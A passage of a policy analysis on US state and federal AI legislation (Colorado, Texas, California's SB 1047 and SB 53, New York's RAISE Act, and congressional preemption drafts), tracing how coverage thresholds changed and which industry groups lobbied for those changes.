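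In April 2025 two of the act's original sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, proposed amendments to remove the duty of reasonable care and exempt some developers of open models. The amendments would also have delayed some duties until April 2028 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and until April 2029 for those with fewer than 100. They did not pass. In August the legislature postponed the whole act from February to June 2026.

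Colorado's model also met resistance in Virginia, where the governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, partly because he thought it would burden small firms and start-ups without large legal departments.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, 17 days later. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

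### Who the 2026 act covers

The new act still covers most of the private sector. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to any "person doing business in Colorado" that develops or deploys a covered system, whatever its size. The act covers a system if its output affects the outcome of a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The employment category requires a possible employer-employee relationship, so software that selects freelancers appears to fall outside that category.

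The act does not cover calculators, spell-checkers, fraud prevention or advertising. It also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer avoid some duties by ruling out high-risk uses.

Covered organisations no longer owe a general duty of reasonable care. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask the deployer to correct wrong data or have a human reconsider the decision. The deployer must provide human review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable".

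Several industries obtained gentler terms, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act:

| Organisation | Position under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Insurer | Counts as compliant in its insurance business if the state's separate law on insurers' algorithms applies to it |
| Hospital or other body under the federal health privacy law | Exempt from most duties, but must give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions on financial assistance |
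| Maker of a federally regulated medical device | Exempt for the device |
| Lender | Covered, but a federal credit notice can double as the state notice if it contains the same information |
| School or college under the federal student privacy law | Covered, but can use its existing procedures for student records |
| Small employer | Covered, with no size threshold |

The relief for insurers and hospitals does not extend to hiring. A hospital that uses software to choose patients' treatments is largely exempt, but if it uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it has the same duties as any other employer.

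The 2026 act relies mainly on transparency, as technology companies had sought. In September 2025 an executive at TechNet, the technology association, called transparency rules "a more workable path" than some heavier mandates, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025). But other pressures also favored the change. The original act's sponsors had already tried to remove its duty of care, the governor had doubted it from the start, and a court had just blocked it. Bloomberg Government's account does not mention the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and the 2026 act's text does not show which association asked for each exemption.

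### Texas: two bills by one sponsor

Representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote both Texas bills, each titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. He filed the first, HB 1709, in December 2024. It borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 act and never reached a committee. In March 2025 he filed HB 149, which the governor signed that June. The table compares *H.B. No. 1709* with the enacted text of *H.B. No. 149*.

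| Subject | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully; relief for insurers and banks |
| Yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Nobody |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
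| Explaining a decision to someone who appeals | Deployers | Nobody |
| Ban on social scoring | Everyone | Government bodies |
| Ban on certain biometric identification | Everyone | Government bodies |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that can lead to unfair treatment. As filed, HB 149 exempted "any artificial intelligence system developed or deployed for commercial purposes" from its ban on social scoring, according to the Texas Legislature. The enacted version drops that exemption but applies the ban only to government bodies, so it still does not cover companies.

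Private companies remain subject to several bans that depend on intent, such as the ban on building AI that deliberately encourages suicide or crime. The ban on discrimination also requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove. Suppose a company's hiring software rejects twice as many women as men, and nobody planned it. HB 1709 would have required the company to check for that risk every year, but HB 149 does not.

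HB 149's coverage also changed between filing and enactment. The filed bill required only government agencies to tell people they were dealing with AI. The final text added health care providers and dropped a right to appeal automated decisions, which the filed bill had kept from HB 1709. Late Senate amendments exempted hospital districts and universities, according to *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025).

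The law also exempted AI systems that detect fraud, security incidents or other illegal activity from Texas's older rules on companies' use of biometric data. This probably allows a shop to scan faces for known shoplifters. Illinois legislators had repeatedly proposed a similar exception without passing it.

Impact assessments reappeared in a separate bill on government AI, Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 1964* (2025). This version, from a House committee, required state agencies and the vendors they contracted with to deploy or use AI systems to assess those that control important decisions about government services. The bill would have covered a company because it worked for the government, whereas Illinois exempts government contractors from its biometric law.

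### Who changed the Texas bill

Capriglione had invited comments on a draft in October 2024, before filing HB 1709. All the business groups that responded asked him to remove individuals' right to sue, according to TCJL, and the filed bill left it out. TCJL also commented in detail on other provisions but reported that the significant changes it hoped for did not occur.

The larger change came with HB 149. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* reports that Capriglione overhauled his bill in response to criticism from business and free-market groups. He told IAPP that he had been "listening to industry". Removing private-sector duties therefore counts as a credited change, though the credit goes to a broad group that included more than trade associations. According to Americans for Tax Reform, more than 20 policy organisations had jointly criticised the first draft.

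A lawyer interviewed by IAPP suggested that Texas might have scaled back the law to discourage Congress from banning state AI rules. Capriglione said he had filed the bill and done most of the work before Congress raised the idea of a ban. He also gave a practical reason for regulating government, saying such limits were "easier to get done because it's a public process". San Francisco's council had a similar advantage when it restricted its own departments' use of facial recognition.

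Industry had little reason to resist the limits on government. NetChoice, an association of online businesses, called the rules against government abuse "unobjectionable" but opposed HB 149, partly because of a section that would have barred online services from using AI to block or demote users for their political speech. The enacted law omits that section. Legislators may have wanted to avoid another lawsuit, since NetChoice had recently won a Supreme Court case on a similar Texas law.

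A Senate committee gave insurers and banks relief from the discrimination rule. TCJL's *AI* explains that other laws already bar them from discriminating, but it does not identify who requested the relief. TCJL argued that energy companies, utilities and manufacturers were also heavily regulated, and complained that legislators had "generally ignored" its points. When the committee heard the bill on 1 May 2025, the Texas Association of Business and TechNet testified without taking a side, according to the Texas Senate's witness list.

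### California's privacy agency narrows its definitions

In May 2025 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, approved changes to its draft rules on automated decisions. The revised definition covered technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning that a business acts on the output without human involvement. The board also dropped provisions on "extensive profiling", which included monitoring employees, students and public places. It limited the covered decisions to providing or denying financial services, housing, education, work or health care.

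The definition matters, for example, when a company's hiring program ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and picks one. Colorado's act covers the program because the ranking affects who gets the job, so the company would have to explain the program's role to rejected applicants. Texas would not require that explanation. Under California's revised draft, the company could argue that the recruiter made the choice, while an applicant could reply that nobody read the other 480 applications.

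Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported that the agency's board had begun narrowing the rules in April as opposition grew from business lobbyists and state lawmakers. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member, warned that passing the rules would bring repeated lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom and state legislators also wrote to the agency, urging it to leave AI to the legislature. Any of these pressures could explain the new wording, and the change does not count as a match without a dated request for it from an association.

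### The letters against AB 1018

In the legislature, AB 1018 would have required developers and deployers to test decision systems and given people a right to notice, correction and appeal. CalChamber wanted it to cover only systems that fully replace human decisions, a standard close to the one the privacy agency's board had approved three months earlier. In an August 2025 letter, CalChamber argued that the bill could cover an ordinary appointment calendar, since a full calendar might prevent someone from getting a service or an interview. It also gave the example of software that routes callers to the right department of a medical centre.

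By then the author of AB 1018 had already made concessions, dropping a right to opt out of automated decisions, removing local enforcement and largely sparing deployers from outside audits. These changes lightened duties or enforcement, but the bill still covered businesses of every size. Illinois legislators similarly limited damages under the state's biometric law but did not change which businesses it covered. California's legislature did not pass AB 1018 in 2025.

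The calendar example may have had more effect in Colorado. The 2026 act excludes "routine scheduling" and "customer service triage" unless they affect whether someone gets a service. This wording addresses the objections raised in California, but Colorado's own businesses or drafters could equally have come up with it.

### Whether the developer or the deployer pays

BSA, a software trade association, objected that California's AB 1018 expected every company in the supply chain to test for high-risk uses, which it called "not feasible", according to StateScoop's *Big Tech group calls for California high-risk AI bill to narrow its scope*. It wanted the law to assign each company duties that fit its actual role. BSA's members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, which sell software that other businesses use to make decisions.

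BSA's argument has some merit, because a company that sells general scoring software may not know whether a customer will use it to rank sales leads or loan applicants. But an employer that buys the software usually can't inspect its training data, and a small employer may lack the skill to test it. If the law makes the developer responsible only for describing its product, the employer, lender or hospital that uses it has to do more of the work of finding and correcting unfair decisions. Dividing responsibility by role therefore tends to favour BSA's members over their customers.

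TCJL warned that Texas courts might have no power over developers based elsewhere, which would leave the developers' Texas business customers to pay the penalty for a faulty product.

Colorado legislators argued in 2025 over a proposed replacement for the 2024 act that would have made developers jointly liable with deployers for discrimination, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either. Technology companies objected. Titone wanted developers to share liability, because a disclosure rule alone would leave a rejected applicant with no remedy.

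Under the 2026 act, a court divides responsibility according to each company's fault. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the developer 30 percent at fault, the developer would normally owe $30,000 and the employer $70,000. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the system in a way that the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to. This approach avoids the joint liability that the industry opposed. The act also keeps some of what Titone wanted by generally voiding contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other company, so a large software company cannot use its standard contract to pass its share to customers.

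After an adverse decision, the deployer must still let the person affected request details of the system and the data used, but only as far as the developer has supplied them. The developer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer it is doing so.

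## Frontier AI in California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature also considered two bills by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate the few companies that train frontier models. Trade associations opposed both, and one of their main complaints was that the bills left out small developers, who might also build dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar criticism when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

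### What counted as a covered model

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their largest models could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, a duty that SB 53 does not impose.

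According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the 20 March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). This second criterion would have covered a developer that matched a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the compute.

Writing for a coalition of trade associations, CalChamber called the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" and argued that a smaller or less capable model could present much greater risks than a large one. The committee's staff worried instead that nobody knew who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer.

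By 5 June the benchmark clause was gone. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud computing prices. The newsletter writer thezvi thought the change severely weakened the bill (*SB 1047 Is Weakened*). The coalition had not asked for this edit, and the committee's staff had raised the benchmark problem themselves, so the coalition's objection does not count as a match.

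The cost threshold would have narrowed the bill's coverage as computing prices fell. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations cost $150 million. If prices halved, the same run would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would have to use about 1.3 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold. If prices halved again, it would have to use about 2.7 × 10^26. A fixed compute threshold on its own broadens coverage as prices fall, because more developers can afford to reach it.

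### Modified copies

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to FastDemocracy. Several of the changes concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. They had to decide when a company that fine-tuned someone else's model would count as the developer of a new one.

| Version of SB 1047 | When a fine-tuned copy counted as a new model | Who could change the thresholds |
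|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original compute | Only the legislature |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations | From 2027, a new state division could change the compute thresholds |
| Final text, August | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million | From 2027, an existing state agency could change the compute thresholds, but not the dollar amounts |

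Replacing the percentage with a fixed number made little difference for models trained with just over 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it lowered the threshold at which a fine-tuner became responsible from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25.

Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) doubted this was workable, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a lot. According to a leak, OpenAI had trained its GPT-4 model on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI had reported changes in behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the leaked figure.

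CalChamber argued that responsibility should rest with the user who intended harm. It said developers could not publish open models if they had to answer for uses beyond their control. The August amendments partly addressed this objection. The original developer would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and no state agency could lower that amount. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a model to legal work would therefore have been exempt unless a new law changed the threshold.

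In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credits the amendments to talks with industry, academic and open-source groups, but does not name a trade association. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

One of CalChamber's objections helped remove an exemption from SB 1047. Earlier versions let a developer avoid most duties by showing that its model had no hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to decide this before training. CalChamber called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee quoted the complaint and removed the exemption, adding that it made little sense to excuse some models above a threshold meant to identify risky ones. Every developer of a covered model would then have had to carry out the risk assessments.

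### The letters and the veto

By June 2024, CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had all formally opposed SB 1047. In a letter for the coalition, CalChamber said that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk applications. Chamber of Progress argued that lighter treatment for models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers, because fewer newcomers would train models from scratch.

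In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor on 22 August to veto the bill. The chamber did not discuss the thresholds, but it warned that the bill could hinder open models and deter small businesses from building on them. It cited similar concerns from two California members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

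In his veto message, Newsom criticised "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which he said could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

CalChamber had made both of the veto message's arguments in its letters that spring. This does not show that CalChamber persuaded Governor Newsom, since others had also criticised the bill's scope. The veto left every developer uncovered, whatever the size of its models, and CalChamber's coalition had proposed no text that would have covered small developers.

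### SB 53 in July 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener used its recommendations to write SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law does not set safety standards or forbid developers to release a model.

The 8 July version of the bill applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation, but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If smaller developers turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risks, the Attorney General would have to report to the legislature and wait for a new law.

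On 16 July Wiener agreed to add an annual revenue threshold of $100 million so that the bill would not burden start-ups. In its analysis for that day's hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the AI developer Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. The committee presented the new threshold as an answer to the working group's doubts about relying on compute. But the working group had also warned against general thresholds based on a developer's size.

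Chamber of Progress attacked what it called the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 53 had no such threshold. The description fitted SB 1047.

### What changed by September

The next major version, dated 5 September, created two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

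In its analysis of this version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that changes had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Some changes reduced penalties or duties. For example, legislators dropped independent audits, which the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) had called premature two weeks earlier. Other changes affected who or what the bill covered. The table compares these with the position CalChamber's coalition had taken in a letter of 12 July.

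| Coverage change by 5 September | The coalition's position in July |
|---|---|
| Higher revenue threshold for the main duties, up from $100 million to $500 million | Opposed any test based on the developer's size |
| Fewer duties for frontier developers below that threshold | No request |
| No coverage of a developer's models below 10^26 operations | Wanted a definition of "frontier" that did not capture every big model |
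| Advisory report in place of the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Opposed the power |
| No need to count risks from lawful activity of the federal government | Wanted an exclusion for federal operations |
| No need to count risks from information that is already public | Wanted this exclusion |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | Opposed counting contractors as employees |
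| Ban on local rules for frontier models | No request |

The coalition had listed six things to leave out of the definition of catastrophic risk. The September version excludes three of them: public information, federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The other three, blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, remain within the definition in some form. The three exclusions count as credited changes because they appeared in the text within two months of the coalition's list and the committee credited the opposition as a group.

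The federal exclusion does not exempt developers that sell to the government. A company that sells a model to the army must still publish its safety framework and report incidents, but it does not have to count the army's lawful use among its catastrophic risks. The July text of the bill already did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

No association appears to have asked for a $500 million threshold. The coalition objected to the threshold in any form, and the committee did not explain the new figure. Wiener also had his own reason to narrow the bill, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

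### A developer with $300 million in revenue

A hypothetical developer illustrates the effect of each version. It has no affiliates, earned $300 million last year, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million.

| Version | Why the company is covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | All |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | All |
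| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | All |
| SB 53, 16 July 2025 | Also has more than $100 million in revenue | All |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, but less than $500 million in revenue | Basic ones only |

Under the September version, this company must publish a short report when it releases the model, giving its website, contact details, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. It must also report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The committee's account of the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, mentions only large frontier developers, so this company may not face that penalty if it fails to report an incident.

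The September version covered more of the smaller companies. Under the July amendments, a developer with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had no duties, because its revenue was below the $100 million threshold. The September version gave that developer the basic duties. It also counted affiliates' revenue, which extended the upper tier to more developers. If a corporation with $2 billion in revenue owned the same developer, all the duties would apply.

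### A request for wider coverage

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote again after the September amendments. They were "concerned about the bill's focus on 'large developers' to the exclusion of other developers", and cited the working group's warning about size thresholds, including its example of DeepSeek. They also wrote that the bill applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it also placed basic duties on developers below that threshold.

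On its face, this was a request to cover more developers, much as telephone companies asked in 1994 to extend the wiretap law to their competitors. There are signs that competition mattered here too. In July the coalition had urged legislators to take "competing viewpoints in industry" seriously to avoid giving some companies an advantage. Any developer above the threshold has a reason to want rivals below it to bear the same costs.

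But the coalition did not suggest wording that would add small developers. In its July letter, it rejected compute, training cost and company size as tests, and said that the bill should not capture all big models. It suggested that the bill could instead anticipate benchmarks for model capabilities, which national or international bodies had yet to develop. If coverage had depended on such benchmarks alone, the bill might have covered nobody at first. The coalition also warned in the letter against stifling innovation by developers with fewer resources, even though it complained that the bill left them out.

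The request for wider coverage failed, and the revenue threshold instead rose fivefold after July. The request was more useful as an argument against the bill, because Newsom had already accepted a version of it in 2024 and it let large companies' representatives criticise a safety bill for being too weak.

BSA, by contrast, asked legislators to address high-risk uses of AI instead of regulating large models as such, because the same model might help run a hospital or write a recipe. Its members included OpenAI, Microsoft and many companies that sell software to other businesses. A law on high-risk uses would probably put more of the duties on the companies that use the models, as the EU's AI Act does for hiring software. BSA also argued that businesses deploying models have more resources to manage risk than individual users do.

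### Revenue against compute

Anthropic supported SB 53 in its own name and expected the law to cover it. It told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and that smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Without a law, it warned, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that already publishes safety documents loses little from the rule, while a competitor that does not would have to start. Anthropic called this "a level playing field", though the rule would not cover smaller companies. Like Microsoft in Washington State, Anthropic backed a rule that trade associations opposed.

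*More on SB 53*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, made the strongest criticism of the revenue threshold. It argued that if the law is about dangerous capabilities, a model is no safer because "a lean startup trained it". It also objected that costs jump suddenly at the threshold, which can discourage growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million takes on the full set of duties, even if its model has not changed. The newsletter conceded that there is a practical argument for sparing small firms, since expensive compliance could protect established developers from new competitors.

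Revenue is also a poor guide to whether a company is in the AI business. About 9,100 US companies, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Few are likely to be covered, because they would also have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Out of Control expected nearly all of them to license a model instead, and read the bill as letting them customise it without counting as developers.

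A reader of the newsletter questioned that interpretation. The bill counts the compute from "the original training run" as well as from later fine-tuning. If the original run counts even when someone else carried it out, a large retailer that slightly adjusted a licensed model could exceed the 10^26 threshold. The definition of a developer suggests otherwise, since it refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". SB 1047's final text had addressed this problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. In September, the trade associations asked for a related clarification that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.

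Compute is a rough sign of what a model might be able to do, and revenue shows whether its developer can afford to comply. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, so most of them don't cover a small company with a very capable model, or a rich company that reaches the same capability with less compute. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties.

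### The loss of the updating power

The working group had advised legislators to ensure that thresholds could change quickly and that officials could replace the measures themselves if they stopped working. The Attorney General's power in the July version partly allowed this, but New York's similar bill included no such power. CalChamber's coalition agreed that the law should adapt but argued that the Attorney General lacked expertise and should "by no means" have unchecked authority to decide whom the law covered. It suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee would give more assurance.

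The September version came close to that suggestion. It requires the California Department of Technology to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies each year, and to recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department may propose tests based on a model's capabilities, but the legislature does not have to act on its recommendations.

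There is fairly strong evidence that the opposition caused this change. The coalition objected to the power in a dated letter, the power was then removed, and the committee listed its removal among the changes made for opponents. The working group's report doesn't explain the removal, because it recommended keeping such mechanisms. However, the committee's account hasn't been tested against other explanations, and the Attorney General's office or legislators worried about cost could have wanted the same result.

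The new arrangement affects how associations can lobby. A company opposed to an Attorney General's regulation would have had to object during rule-making or go to court. Now any extension of coverage needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, and opponents can block it at any one of those points. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

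## Frontier AI in New York, other states and Congress

New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold within months, in place of a test based on training cost. A bipartisan draft in Congress used much the same definition in June 2026, but the bill that followed in July replaced it with a test that depends mainly on spending. Technology associations were also seeking preemption, which can free companies from a state law without changing its definitions.

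### New York's first test: training cost

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) applied its duties to any "large developer", defined, regardless of revenue, as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model normally counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, the same two conditions as in SB 1047.

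The act defined a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organisation, so it would not have covered a government laboratory that trained its own model. It exempted universities doing academic research. A company that only used somebody else's model had no duties, but one that bought all the intellectual property rights to a model took on the developer's duties. The act did not exempt open models, because it counted letting third parties modify or copy a model as deploying it.

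### The governor's redline

Governor Kathy Hochul had until 20 December 2025 to sign or veto the act. Early that month she proposed replacing its entire text with the wording of SB 53, as Lapowsky (2025) reported in the online publication Transformer. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* gave a similar account. Both reports relied on anonymous sources who had seen her proposal.

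Hochul signed the act on 19 December. The signed text still contained the training-cost test, but she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace it in the new year, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

| | Legislature, June 2025 | Governor's redline, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the redline |
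| Other developers above 10^26 operations | No duties | Basic duties, as in SB 53 | Basic duties |
| Smaller models copied from frontier models | Counted as frontier models above $5 million in computing costs | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The hypothetical California developer with $300 million in revenue and a $150 million training run would have had every duty under the June text. Under the amended law it has only the basic ones, mainly to publish a short report with each new model and to report serious safety incidents. The amendment also extended the basic duties to some developers that the June text did not cover, such as one that passed 10^26 operations at a cost of $80 million.

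The redline also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate had covered distilled models regardless of cost, but legislators then added the $5 million minimum. Lapowsky reports that the clause was meant to keep companies such as DeepSeek under the act, and one source complained that the governor had "let China off the hook". The June text was less certain to cover such companies than the complaint implies. A distilled model could count as a frontier model, but its developer still had to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A company that made only distilled models at $6 million each would have had to make 17 of them to be covered.

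Legislators got back some of the duties. The final law keeps their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers must also register with a new state office, which can impose further reporting requirements. The main difference in coverage from SB 53 is an exemption for academic research and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

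### Who wanted New York to copy California

Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups wanted the act to follow SB 53 more closely. According to Lapowsky, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the redline, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched an advertisement against Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. One person who had reviewed the redline guessed that the fund had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that she judges legislation on its merits and that donations have no effect. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

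However, Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC, the local technology association, had sought. In negotiations Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and the governor's text did not reflect those preferences. If that is right, the redline can't be explained as a concession to the association closest to the negotiations. The sources disliked the redline and had a reason to make it look extreme. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and Lapowsky does not specify whether its preferences concerned coverage or duties.

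Hochul had other reasons to choose California's text. President Trump had just announced an executive order against state AI laws, and some people were already proposing SB 53 as a national standard. Copying it made New York's law harder to attack as another conflicting state rule. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. This supports a role for industry in general, but the changes can't be tied to any particular trade association because there is no dated association request for the $500 million threshold in New York.

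### Changing coverage through preemption

Federal preemption can free companies from a state rule without changing the rule's text. The final wording of the hypothetical face-scanning law covered only a supermarket chain. If Congress barred states from regulating biometric technology, the chain would be free to scan its customers, even though the state's definitions, exceptions and thresholds would remain on the books. If Congress also passed its own rule, the federal definitions would determine whether the chain was covered.

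The broadest recent attempt was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have covered rules for deployers, such as Colorado's first AI act, as well as rules for developers. Its supporters shortened it to five years, seeking a compromise, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

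On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order itself does not release any company from a state law, since only a court or Congress could do that, but it gives states a reason to narrow or drop their laws.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. In its framework, it argued that states should keep general child-protection laws but should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update.

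### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. This is close to the White House's distinction between development and use, so the draft's limit on states matches the White House's framework better than it matches any association's request.

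The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely matched those in the California and New York laws and in SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had just passed. The draft added a revenue test for the lower tier as well, so developers with revenue of $50 million or less would have had no duties. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that most deployers were outside the draft's direct scope.

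By preempting state laws, the draft would have changed which companies had to follow AI rules in California. The state's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained that the draft would override AB 2013 and require transparency only at the frontier, "exempting open source-developers, startups, and lower resourced organizations". Those exemptions would have taken effect without a vote in California's legislature. The draft would also have overridden part of a California law that makes companies with more than a million monthly users watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced it, leaving even the largest companies without a binding watermarking rule.

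In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It drops the June draft's minimum revenue for basic duties and replaces the $500 million threshold with two higher tiers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

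Three hypothetical developers, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show what the new test does:

| Developer | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Basic duties | Safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Retail group with $2 billion in revenue each year and $300 million in AI spending over three years | Main duties | Basic duties |
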